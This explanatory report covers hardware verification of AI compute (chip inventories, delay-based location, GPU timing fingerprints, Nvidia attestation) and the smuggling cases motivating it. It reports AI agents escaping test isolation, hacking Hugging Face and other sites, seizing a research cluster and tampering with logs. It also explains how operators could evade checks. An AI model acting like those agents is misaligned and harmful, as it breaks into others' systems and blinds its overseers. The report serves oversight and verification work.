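# Hardware monitoring and auditing of AI compute providers as a negotiated safety measure

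## What hardware monitoring checks, and why it is being proposed

In hardware monitoring of AI compute, an outside party, the verifier, checks the chips on which companies train and run AI models. The verifier may be an auditor, a chip maker, a government agency or an international body. The company being inspected, the operator, is usually a cloud provider or an AI developer with its own data centres. The operator first declares what chips it has, where they are and what work they run. The verifier then looks for evidence that the declaration is false or incomplete.

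Much of the research concerns a treaty that does not yet exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a scenario in which the United States and China each check that the other is keeping an agreement on AI, but it notes that many of the same methods would also serve a national regulator. The subject moved closer to practice in 2026 because of the suspected smuggling of chips to China and a largely unrelated series of incidents in which AI agents accessed other people's computers without permission.

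### The parts of an AI data centre

The innermost part is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the Nvidia H100. Stacks of fast memory beside the processor hold the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the data the chip is working on. The processor and memory share a board with power circuits and connectors. The device also stores firmware, the low-level software that starts it and controls it beneath the operating system.

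A typical AI server holds eight accelerators, one or two ordinary processors, network cards and disks. It also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the server is off. Staff use it to remotely restart the server, read its temperatures and install firmware. Anyone who takes over this controller can control much of the server, so an inspection that covers only the accelerators is incomplete.

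Network links join accelerators inside a server, servers inside a rack and racks across a hall. The site supplies power, cooling and physical security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a cluster, which is computing equipment, from a data centre, which is the facility that houses one or more clusters. The distinction matters because an operator could keep an undeclared cluster inside a declared data centre.

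Ownership is divided in the same way. For example, a start-up might rent 512 accelerators (64 servers) for three months from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. The start-up owns its data, its code and the weights of the model it trains, but no physical equipment. The neocloud owns the servers and the network and decides which machines the start-up gets. A landlord may own the building and sell the neocloud space and electricity. The chip maker writes the accelerators' firmware, and technicians from the server maker or a repair firm replace boards that fail.

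None of these parties has all the information. The landlord can read the electricity meter but doesn't know what the power is used for. The neocloud knows who its customer is, but not necessarily what work the customer is doing. The start-up knows what the work is but would struggle to tell whether someone had altered the chips it runs on.

### Two motives: diverted chips and escaped agents

The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Late in 2025 President Trump allowed sales of one powerful Nvidia model, the H200, but "nothing above" it, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it (Hindustan Times, *US Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia used shell companies*). The most discussed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of routing chips on to China. C4ADS, a nonprofit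 that investigates illicit networks, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025 and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The $4.6 billion figure counts purchases and does not prove that the chips reached China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it looked into the allegations in 2025 and refuted them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company "counted every one" of the chips. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that as of 1 December 2026 no charges or court filings were public and most of the account rested on unnamed officials. The Korea Times' *US seeks answers on Nvidia's sale of chips to China,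 Bessent says* (2026) reported in late November that Bessent was still asking who had been in charge of compliance at Nvidia and at what level of the business people knew. Whether Megaspeed is guilty matters less here than the state of the evidence. The chip count came from Nvidia, which sold the chips, and a count by a party with no stake in the sale would have settled at least part of the question.

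Concern about runaway agents has a different history. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 10 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message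 board. METR's figures, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, are about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

More cases followed. Transluce, an AI safety nonprofit, attributed intrusions at an Australian government website and at Data USA, a public statistics service, to OpenAI's agents; it also found a third, at a university library in New Mexico, whose origin remains unclear, as Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleges more than 80 incidents in all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to hold a lasting network of hijacked machines across the internet, a warning that IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* relays.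 If he is right, undeclared AI work could turn up on fleets whose operators have done nothing wrong and know nothing about it. (A fleet is all the accelerators that one company operates, across its sites.)

Hardware monitoring probably would not have caught the July intrusion. The chips were running an evaluation that OpenAI had started, and a power meter on the rack would have recorded activity roughly consistent with that. The remedies OpenAI announced mostly involve software and training: better-isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights, and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning.

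The argument for adding hardware is narrower and depends on the source of the evidence. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the inquiry, mentions attempts to tamper with logs. An operator in that position could unknowingly submit a false declaration. A sensor that the operator's software cannot reach would at least provide an independent reading to check the declaration against.

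### Three meanings of "clean"

Calling a fleet "clean" can mean any of three things: the chips are genuine and where the operator says they are, nobody has altered them or their firmware, or they run no undeclared work. Passing a check for one gives no assurance about the others, though they are easy to confuse because the same inspection visit might address all three.

The Megaspeed allegation is that Nvidia chips are in a country where they should not be. Even if the suspicion were correct, examining the firmware would find nothing wrong, because the chips would be real Nvidia products with their original firmware, perhaps doing ordinary commercial work.

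A chip can be altered without leaving its declared rack. The main protection against this is secure boot, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved firmware and operating software. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, along with Apple and SpaceX, among the companies whose secure boot has failed. They also cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. These cases show that such protections can fail, but not that anyone has altered a working fleet. Still, an inspector who only counted the chips and read their serial numbers would not notice an altered one.

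A chip can do undeclared work without being stolen or altered. OpenAI describes the July incident as a failure of software isolation, so the accelerators behind it were presumably genuine, unaltered and in their usual place. Export controls have the same gap, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet while the chip stays where its owner declared it. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), in *US moves to curb Chinese remote access to AI chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to stop such use by limiting remote access to advanced chips from Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

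### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for combining these checks. Their RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and adapts a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspection. The verifier first confirms that every declared use of AI chips obeys the rules, then confirms that there are no undeclared uses. If both hold, all use is compliant.

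Declared and undeclared work each present the verifier with two cases. A declaration may be false, so the verifier has to establish that the operator really did the training or other work it describes. A truthful declaration may also reveal a breach, since an operator might openly report a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope nobody notices. Undeclared work can run on hardware the verifier knows about or on hardware the operator has hidden.

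A monitoring scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared work on known chips 90% of the time and a hidden cluster 40% of the time. A rational violator would build the hidden cluster, so the overall detection rate would be close to 40%.

An operator could also evade the rules by staying below the limit in two places. If the rules apply from 4,000 chips upward, an operator could run undeclared work on 3,000 chips in a known data centre and 3,000 more in a hidden one. Neither group would be detected, though together they exceed the limit. The paper addresses this in a footnote by setting the limit for each check at half the overall one, here 2,000, so that the chips missed by both checks still total less than 4,000.

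The scheme covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They chose this limit partly to spare small users and partly because small violations can't be distinguished from measurement error. The limit suits a treaty on training frontier models better than it suits the concerns of 2026, since a few hundred smuggled chips fall below it and a four-day intrusion almost certainly does too.

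They count chips rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up hardly any physical space. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that chips are easier to monitor than buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, but the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch.

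To carry out the checks, Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which would in its full form cover every part of the problem:

- On-chip security features make the accelerator itself keep signed records of what it has run, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
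- Analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw from outside the chip, while secured computers re-run samples of the declared work and test whether the declared total accounts for the measurements.
- Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected and non-public way to report violations.
- Interviews with personnel may expose a violation through inconsistencies between their answers.
- National intelligence agencies gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations.

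The layers are meant to fail for different reasons, so that a violator would have to defeat several of them. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers, both on-chip and off-chip, to be open to circumvention until much more research is done. They think the layers that rely on people could start soonest.

This scheme has categories for only two of the three meanings of "clean". Misplaced chips fall under hidden hardware, and undeclared work has its own category. There is no category for altered chips, even though the on-chip layer works only if chips are unaltered, because a chip with altered firmware could sign a false record of its own activity.

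### Single sweeps, continuous monitoring and consent

A sweep is a one-time check of every device in a fleet, or of a stated sample, while continuous monitoring goes on afterwards. Scher and Thiergart combine the two. In their procedure, inspectors first locate and count the chips using the operator's own report and site visits, and then cameras or on-chip mechanisms monitor them to keep the count accurate. Nvidia has announced a commercial version with inspections after delivery and tracking software, though it has disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

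How quickly a sweep's findings go out of date depends on what inspectors looked for. Moving thousands of accelerators takes trucks and days of labour, but an operator can install new firmware on a server in minutes and start a different job in seconds. Findings about location can therefore stay useful for weeks, while findings about undeclared work cover little more than the moment of inspection unless inspectors can also use records kept securely between sweeps.

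Monitoring also differs in how the verifier gains access. A negotiated measure is one the operator accepts, usually in return for something. Nvidia, for instance, has reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol in its tracking software if they want official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 30 November the company had said it would require the software of all neoclouds outside the United States. A firm that depends on those chips may have little more choice than it would under an order, but the pressure comes from a supplier, not the state.

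The Commerce Department's rule on remote access binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The safety monitors that California's governor has proposed placing inside AI laboratories would also be mandatory. Covert monitoring by intelligence agencies needs no consent. Baker and colleagues see that as its advantage, but they also see a drawback, because third parties have trouble confirming what an agency claims to have found.

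If the operator consents, a verifier can enter the building, attach sensors and perhaps look temporarily at the code, all of which are hard to arrange otherwise. Scher and Thiergart think that seeing the code would make it much easier to tell one kind of work from another by its power use. In return, the operator gets a say in the terms. OpenAI, for example, invited METR investigators in but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' renewed push into OpenAI's own systems, which ended with administrator access to a research cluster, continued until 19 July.

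## Counting, identifying and locating the chips

An inventory check tests the simplest meaning of "clean", that the chips are genuine and where the operator says they are. More ambitious checks depend on this one, because a verifier can't measure the power draw or copy the traffic of a chip it doesn't know about.

### An inventory check, step by step

The check starts from the operator's declared list. A useful list has one line per accelerator, giving its model, serial number, server, rack and site, and whether it is in service, in storage or away for repair. An inspector can then pick any line and ask to see that chip. Site totals alone are much less useful because an inspector can test them only by counting every chip.

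Serial numbers connect each line of the list to a physical chip. The maker prints the number on the board and stores it electronically, so an inspector can compare the label, the software reading and the list. However, anyone can print a label, and altered software can report any number. Serial numbers can also be wrong by accident. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation record a bug that made some GB200 chips appear in the inventory with duplicate serial numbers. A duplicate is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation.

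Recent accelerators hold a secret key, fixed at manufacture, that is harder to copy than a label. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. A counterfeit with a copied label can't produce the right signature, and because the number is new each time, the operator can't replay an old answer. Challenging every chip at a site at about the same time helps prevent one chip from being counted as two. The reliability of the result depends on the secrecy of the key and on the chain of certificates that links it to the maker.

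Someone also has to enter the building and count the chips. A physical count can find equipment that isn't on the list, and accelerators that no software will report because they are switched off or disconnected. The count requires opening at least some of the servers, because a closed server looks the same whether it holds eight accelerators or none.

These steps mostly test whether the declared chips exist. To find undeclared chips kept elsewhere, the verifier needs another party's records, above all the chip maker's sales records. Suppose the maker shipped 4,300 accelerators to a neocloud that declares 4,096. The neocloud accounts for 160 of the 204 missing chips with return slips for 60 faulty boards and a resale contract for 100, which leaves 44 unexplained. The verifier then asks the maker whether it received the 60 boards, and looks for the 100 in the buyer's declaration.

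Reconciliation becomes less reliable each time a chip changes hands. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, the nonprofit that traced smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, found purchases made through shell companies and research initiatives. In such cases the maker's records accurately show the sale but name the intermediary instead of the real buyer.

### Dummy servers and the Megaspeed count

An indictment of March 2026 describes how someone might cheat a physical count. US prosecutors accuse people associated with Super Micro, a server maker, of helping to divert around $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware summarises the alleged method as falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, with the real machines shipped onward after inspections.

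If it is accurate, an inspector who only counted boxes would have counted the shells. A signed identity test would have been harder to pass, because an empty shell has no chip to produce the signature. But an operator could still move real machines the day after a visit, so the verifier would have to repeat the test, preferably without warning.

The Megaspeed dispute is about a chip count. Huang says Nvidia has already counted every chip there, but his claim, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, includes no number, date or method.

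Those details matter because a count of deployed chips can rebut the accusation only if the total matches what Megaspeed bought. It would not reveal chips sent elsewhere before installation. A count also goes out of date. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough power for about 68,000 H100s, at roughly one kilowatt each including cooling and other equipment. Any servers Megaspeed had there would have had to move or change owner, so a count from before April would not show where they are now. An outside auditor would need a dated list of serial numbers to compare with Nvidia's sales.

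### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia holds the sales records for its chips, and its Fleet Intelligence service automates part of the inventory check. When Nvidia announced the service's general availability in May, it presented it mainly as a way for data-centre staff to notice overheating, faults and idle machines (NVIDIA, 2026). The service is free to owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use it so that export officials can audit their chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*.

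The customer installs an agent (an ordinary background program, not an AI system) on each server. The agent reads data from the server and its chips, without changing any settings, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. A new server appears there within about one to five minutes. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends. It sends each accelerator's serial number, unique identifier, model and firmware version, and the server's private and public internet addresses, either once or when they change. It repeatedly sends readings such as power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the different arithmetic units are. An expert could use these readings to guess roughly what kind of work a chip is doing. The list does not include the customer's code, data or models.

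The service also runs an integrity check once a day or on demand. The agent retrieves a signed record of the chip's firmware and configuration, a separate Nvidia service compares it with the expected values, and the customer gets a pass or a fail. The check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, can enrol in the service but do not get the check. This is a serious gap for catching smugglers, because the chips that C4ADS found on smuggling routes were A100s, H100s and the AD102 series, all older than Blackwell.

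How the service works out location is less clear. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate the country in which a chip was running. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* disagrees on whether Nvidia had formally confirmed the location function. It cites Reuters' account of the method, in which the software times messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers and is about as precise as ordinary internet location services.

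Nvidia's list of collected data includes the public internet address but no delay measurement, though Nvidia's servers could time the exchange from their own end. An internet address alone is weak evidence of location, because it shows where traffic joins the public internet, and the chip may be somewhere else. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted after the November announcement that Nvidia had given neither a timetable nor an exact method for checking location in audits.

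One of the location entries, each machine's "compute zone", comes from the operator. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in a similar place, such as a data centre, a state or a country. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* page, the customer's own agent now sends this label to the service. An auditor should treat it as part of the operator's declaration and check it against other evidence.

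The service has several other limits:

- It cannot switch off a chip or change how it behaves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid fears of a kill switch.
- It knows nothing about chips that nobody has enrolled. When Nvidia introduced the software, any operator could decline to use it, and Jacobs doubted for that reason that it would do much against smuggling.
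- Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, as Tom's Hardware reported before the November announcement.
- If the agent can't detect one of the accelerators in a server, it reports the others and carries on. An auditor who finds seven chips in an eight-chip server has to ask about the eighth.

A more basic limit is that the agent runs on a machine the operator controls. The integrity check is the only part for which Nvidia describes a signature made by the chip itself. The serial numbers, addresses and power readings pass through software that an operator could alter, and published source code does not prove which version a given server is running. Nvidia also offers inventory reports as digitally signed PDFs. The signature shows that a report came from Nvidia, but Nvidia would also sign a report based on false data from the operator's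 servers.

It is also hard to tell why a machine has stopped reporting, since it may have broken down, lost its connection or been taken out of the country. Customers can have the service automatically remove machines that stay offline, but NVIDIA keeps an audit trail of these removals, and the removed machines still appear in inventory reports. The user guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, so an auditor should check within that time.

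Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 of its chips. TechRadar describes them as data-centre GPUs, which means physical devices. For the worldwide total, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" by the research organisation Epoch AI. The paper doesn't specify whether these are physical chips or H100-equivalents, a unit in which one newer chip can count as several.

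If the 20.2 million are physical chips, Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5% of them. If they are H100-equivalents, and each enrolled chip counts for as much as three H100s, the share is about 1.5%. The worldwide figure presumably includes other makers' chips, so the share of Nvidia's own chips would be somewhat higher. Coverage is small in either unit, and Nvidia has said its own cloud fleet alone contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

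### Location from signal delay

Timing can provide better evidence of location than an internet address, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A message to a chip and the reply together cover the distance between verifier and chip twice. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* therefore obeys:

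*d* ≤ ½ × *t* × 200 km

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km.

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because nearly everything that affects the signal delays it. Cables follow roads and coastlines, network equipment holds messages in queues, the server needs time to answer, and a dishonest operator can add a pause. A reply that takes 10 ms could come from a chip 50 km away, but not from one 2,000 km away.

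A fast reply to a server in Singapore therefore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply shows very little, since the chip could still be nearby. To prove that a chip is not in China, an operator has to get a fast reply from it to a trusted server elsewhere. This is easy in Singapore, because southern China is about 2,000 km away and a 5 ms round trip puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The same result would not distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia, however. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2 ms round trip would not rule out a chip in China.

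A verifier cannot use round-trip times to tell which building a chip is in. The round-trip times to two buildings 100 metres apart differ by about a microsecond, and ordinary delays in network equipment vary by far more than that. A better clock would not help, because the verifier also doesn't know the cable's exact path.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented machines. In their first test, a machine said to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, exchanged signals with 48 servers at known positions, 30 of which gave a usable measurement. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but not Reykjavik, which is more than 3,500 km from Sofia. They had to use other evidence, such as the Bulgarian network that carried the machine's traffic, to settle where the machine was.

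Alpay and Alpay then reversed the direction of the signals for a machine with a B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip. RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, sent signals to the machine from many places at once. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, so the machine was at most 79 km from the device that received it. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

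A second machine, with an older V100 chip, had no measuring device as close, so the result was looser, at 270 km. Precision depends heavily on how near the verifier can get a trusted device to the site. The devices also need checking. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one of the 169 that responded in the B200 test because it reported a delay too short to be physically possible from its registered position. Had they kept it, its circle would have excluded the true location.

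### Identifying a rented chip by its memory timing

A delay test does not establish which chip is at the other end. The same paper, from June 2026, proposes a way for an ordinary customer to identify the chip without the chip maker's help. The method is meant for people who rent a GPU and suspect that the provider might substitute a cheaper one or move the job to a different machine partway through.

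A GPU contains many small processors spread across the chip (170 in an RTX 5090, a consumer model). Each takes a slightly different time to fetch data from a given region of memory, partly because the signals travel different distances. A program that any customer can run measures these times and arranges them in a grid, with a row for each processor and a column for each region. The grid serves as a fingerprint. The program condenses the results into a small certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

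A fingerprint is only useful if it stays the same. Alpay and Alpay ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 readings, which typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average memory access time. On another card, changing the amount of memory in use also made almost no difference.

The timing pattern also reveals the type of chip. The V100's processors showed no grouping. The H200's fell into two groups of 66, and reaching the other half of the memory system took 31 extra cycles. The B200, which is made of two joined pieces of silicon, had two groups of 74 and a corresponding delay of 30 cycles. A provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would find this pattern much harder to fake than the model name. A full B200 reading takes about 2.5 seconds.

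In Alpay and Alpay's test, a classifier told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. An inspector who suspects that someone has swapped one H100 for another needs to tell apart two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test this and rely on earlier research for it. They sampled only five rented GPUs, and in a real fleet the method would have to avoid confusing one chip with any of thousands.

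They also suggest that the fingerprint could solve a known problem with delay tests, where a stand-in machine may reply while the chip is somewhere else. A stand-in could answer quickly but would not have the right fingerprint. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because RIPE Atlas timed replies from the server's network port, not from the GPU, and the certificate combined the two results afterwards. The test doesn't prove that the machine that answered held the chip.

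In a stronger design, the chip itself would sign every timed message. A stand-in would then have to forward each message to the real chip and wait for the answer, which adds delay. Nvidia's location software was to use its GPUs' confidential-computing features, the family of security functions that can produce such signatures. Signing also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle. Alpay and Alpay regard the maker's signed reports as the better option on chips that support them. Their own method can't detect altered firmware, and an operator can refuse to run it.

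### Hardware that nobody declared

All of these methods work only on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how much computing capacity might be undeclared and how small a facility must be for outsiders not to notice it. They cover only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

Public records can identify the owners of most chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining chips, roughly 3.4 million, belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is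 high, since a million chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. To locate the rest, a verifier would need the owners' cooperation or physical signs that outsiders can detect.

The most useful sign in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what a facility would need at three sizes:

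| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Clearly: only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hardly: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
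| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A few outdoor units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar packaged units |

They conclude from this that satellites can reliably find undisguised facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for the exact number is thin. They acknowledge that it rests on one analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centres. The program found every facility in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range, perhaps nearer 3,000 chips than 10,000. A drone or an aircraft would take sharper pictures, but still only of the outside of the building, and it would need access to the airspace.

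Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, that pattern narrows the search considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone. At 0.1 MW, the number of data centres rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. The verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation to use these records, but can use satellite images without anyone's cooperation.

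All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Research on concealment is sparse, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the open literature suggests. Smaller sites also have fewer potential whistleblowers because they employ fewer people.

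Tracking new chips is easier than searching for old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI accelerators need. Only three companies make the high-speed memory these accelerators use. If inspectors followed every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden hardware only once, at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today, but they leave out the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

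How much a hidden facility matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ and the loosest is 10²⁷. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the strict limit in about a month but would need some 80 years to reach the loose one. To pass 10²⁷ within a year, a violator would need around 100,000 chips, roughly the size at which a cluster is hard to hide. Under the strict limit, inspectors would have to find a building that looks much like a supermarket from above. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the limits in any agreement would have to fall over time.

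## What a chip can prove about its own firmware and software

Attestation lets a verifier check a chip's firmware. The chip records which firmware it has loaded, signs the record with a key that the operator should not be able to read, and sends the signed record to the verifier. This is needed because counting and locating chips doesn't show whether anyone has altered their firmware, and the operator controls the server software that might otherwise report a change.

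### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia has published only outlines of how its chips attest to their firmware and software. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the details for the H100 from patents, the open-source parts of the driver, and intercepted messages between driver and chip. A few points remain uncertain, such as which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report, on which Nvidia's patents and an Nvidia talk differ.

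When an H100 powers on, it first runs a short program in read-only memory. Nobody can change this program after manufacture, so later checks can rely on it. The program checks the digital signature on the firmware of a small security processor and runs that firmware only if Nvidia signed it. Some boards also have a Microchip controller outside the GPU that checks the same firmware. Secure boot continues this way, with each stage checking the signature on the next before handing over control.

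Firmware for the processor that manages the GPU usually comes with Nvidia's driver, which copies it into the server's ordinary memory, where the operator could tamper with it. The security processor therefore checks the signature on the first part of this firmware before letting it run, and that part then loads and checks the rest.

Secure boot stops unsigned firmware, but it doesn't tell an outsider which signed version is running. For that the chip measures its firmware, which means computing a hash, a short number that comes out completely different if even one bit of the firmware changes. It then combines certain measurements with a secret that Nvidia burned into the silicon and derives a signing key from the two:

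*attestation key = f(secret in the chip, measurements of the firmware)*

Because the measurements go into the key, altered firmware should end up with a different key from the approved version.

The verifier still has to check whether the key belongs to a real Nvidia chip, which it does by following a chain of five certificates. The chip uses its permanent identity key to sign the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. The device identity certificate ties that identity key to one particular GPU. A provisioner certificate, a model certificate and Nvidia's root certificate sit above it in the chain. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest. Since a tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether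 Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

If the chain is valid, the verifier sends a fresh random number, as in an identity check, and requests the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of approved values for those versions and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

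### What a pass leaves open

Passing attestation shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU started with firmware and settings on Nvidia's approved list, but not what the GPU does afterward. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Nvidia, describes existing GPU attestation as a static check at loading time that doesn't guarantee how the code then behaves. It cites an attack in which malicious input to a flawed GPU program diverts the chip to instructions of the attacker's choosing. A check at loading time misses this attack because the program itself is unaltered.

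One research system records the route a program takes through its code and compares it with a map of permitted routes. Its developers tested it on a small board for robots and other embedded devices, and it relies on a trustworthy operating system and driver. A verifier inspecting a cloud company can't assume that either is trustworthy, because the company may control both.

A larger gap is that attestation doesn't show what work the chip is doing. An operator could train an undeclared model with approved firmware and an approved driver, and the GPU would pass every time. Baker and colleagues propose extending attestation to cover the chip's jobs. The operator would label where in memory a job keeps its model weights and data, the chip's system software would check the labels, and the chip would sign a certificate for each job. The chip would also count the certificates it issued, so that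 the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed. Checking the labels remains an unsolved problem, because an operator could disguise model weights as ordinary data.

Approved firmware may also have undiscovered flaws. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch versions if the company has revoked their driver or VBIOS. A pass from March may therefore be weaker evidence by June, and a verifier would benefit from keeping the full reports, with version numbers, to check against later revocation lists.

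### Confidential computing protects customers and hides their work

Attestation on the H100 is part of a larger feature called confidential computing, which lets a customer use a cloud company's machine without the company being able to read the data. The server's main processor keeps the customer's programs in encrypted memory. The GPU keeps its share in a protected region that the rest of the server can't read, and the two encrypt what they send each other. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer's software checks the GPU's attestation report. (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service doesn't run its integrity check on H100s, but they can produce signed reports this way.)

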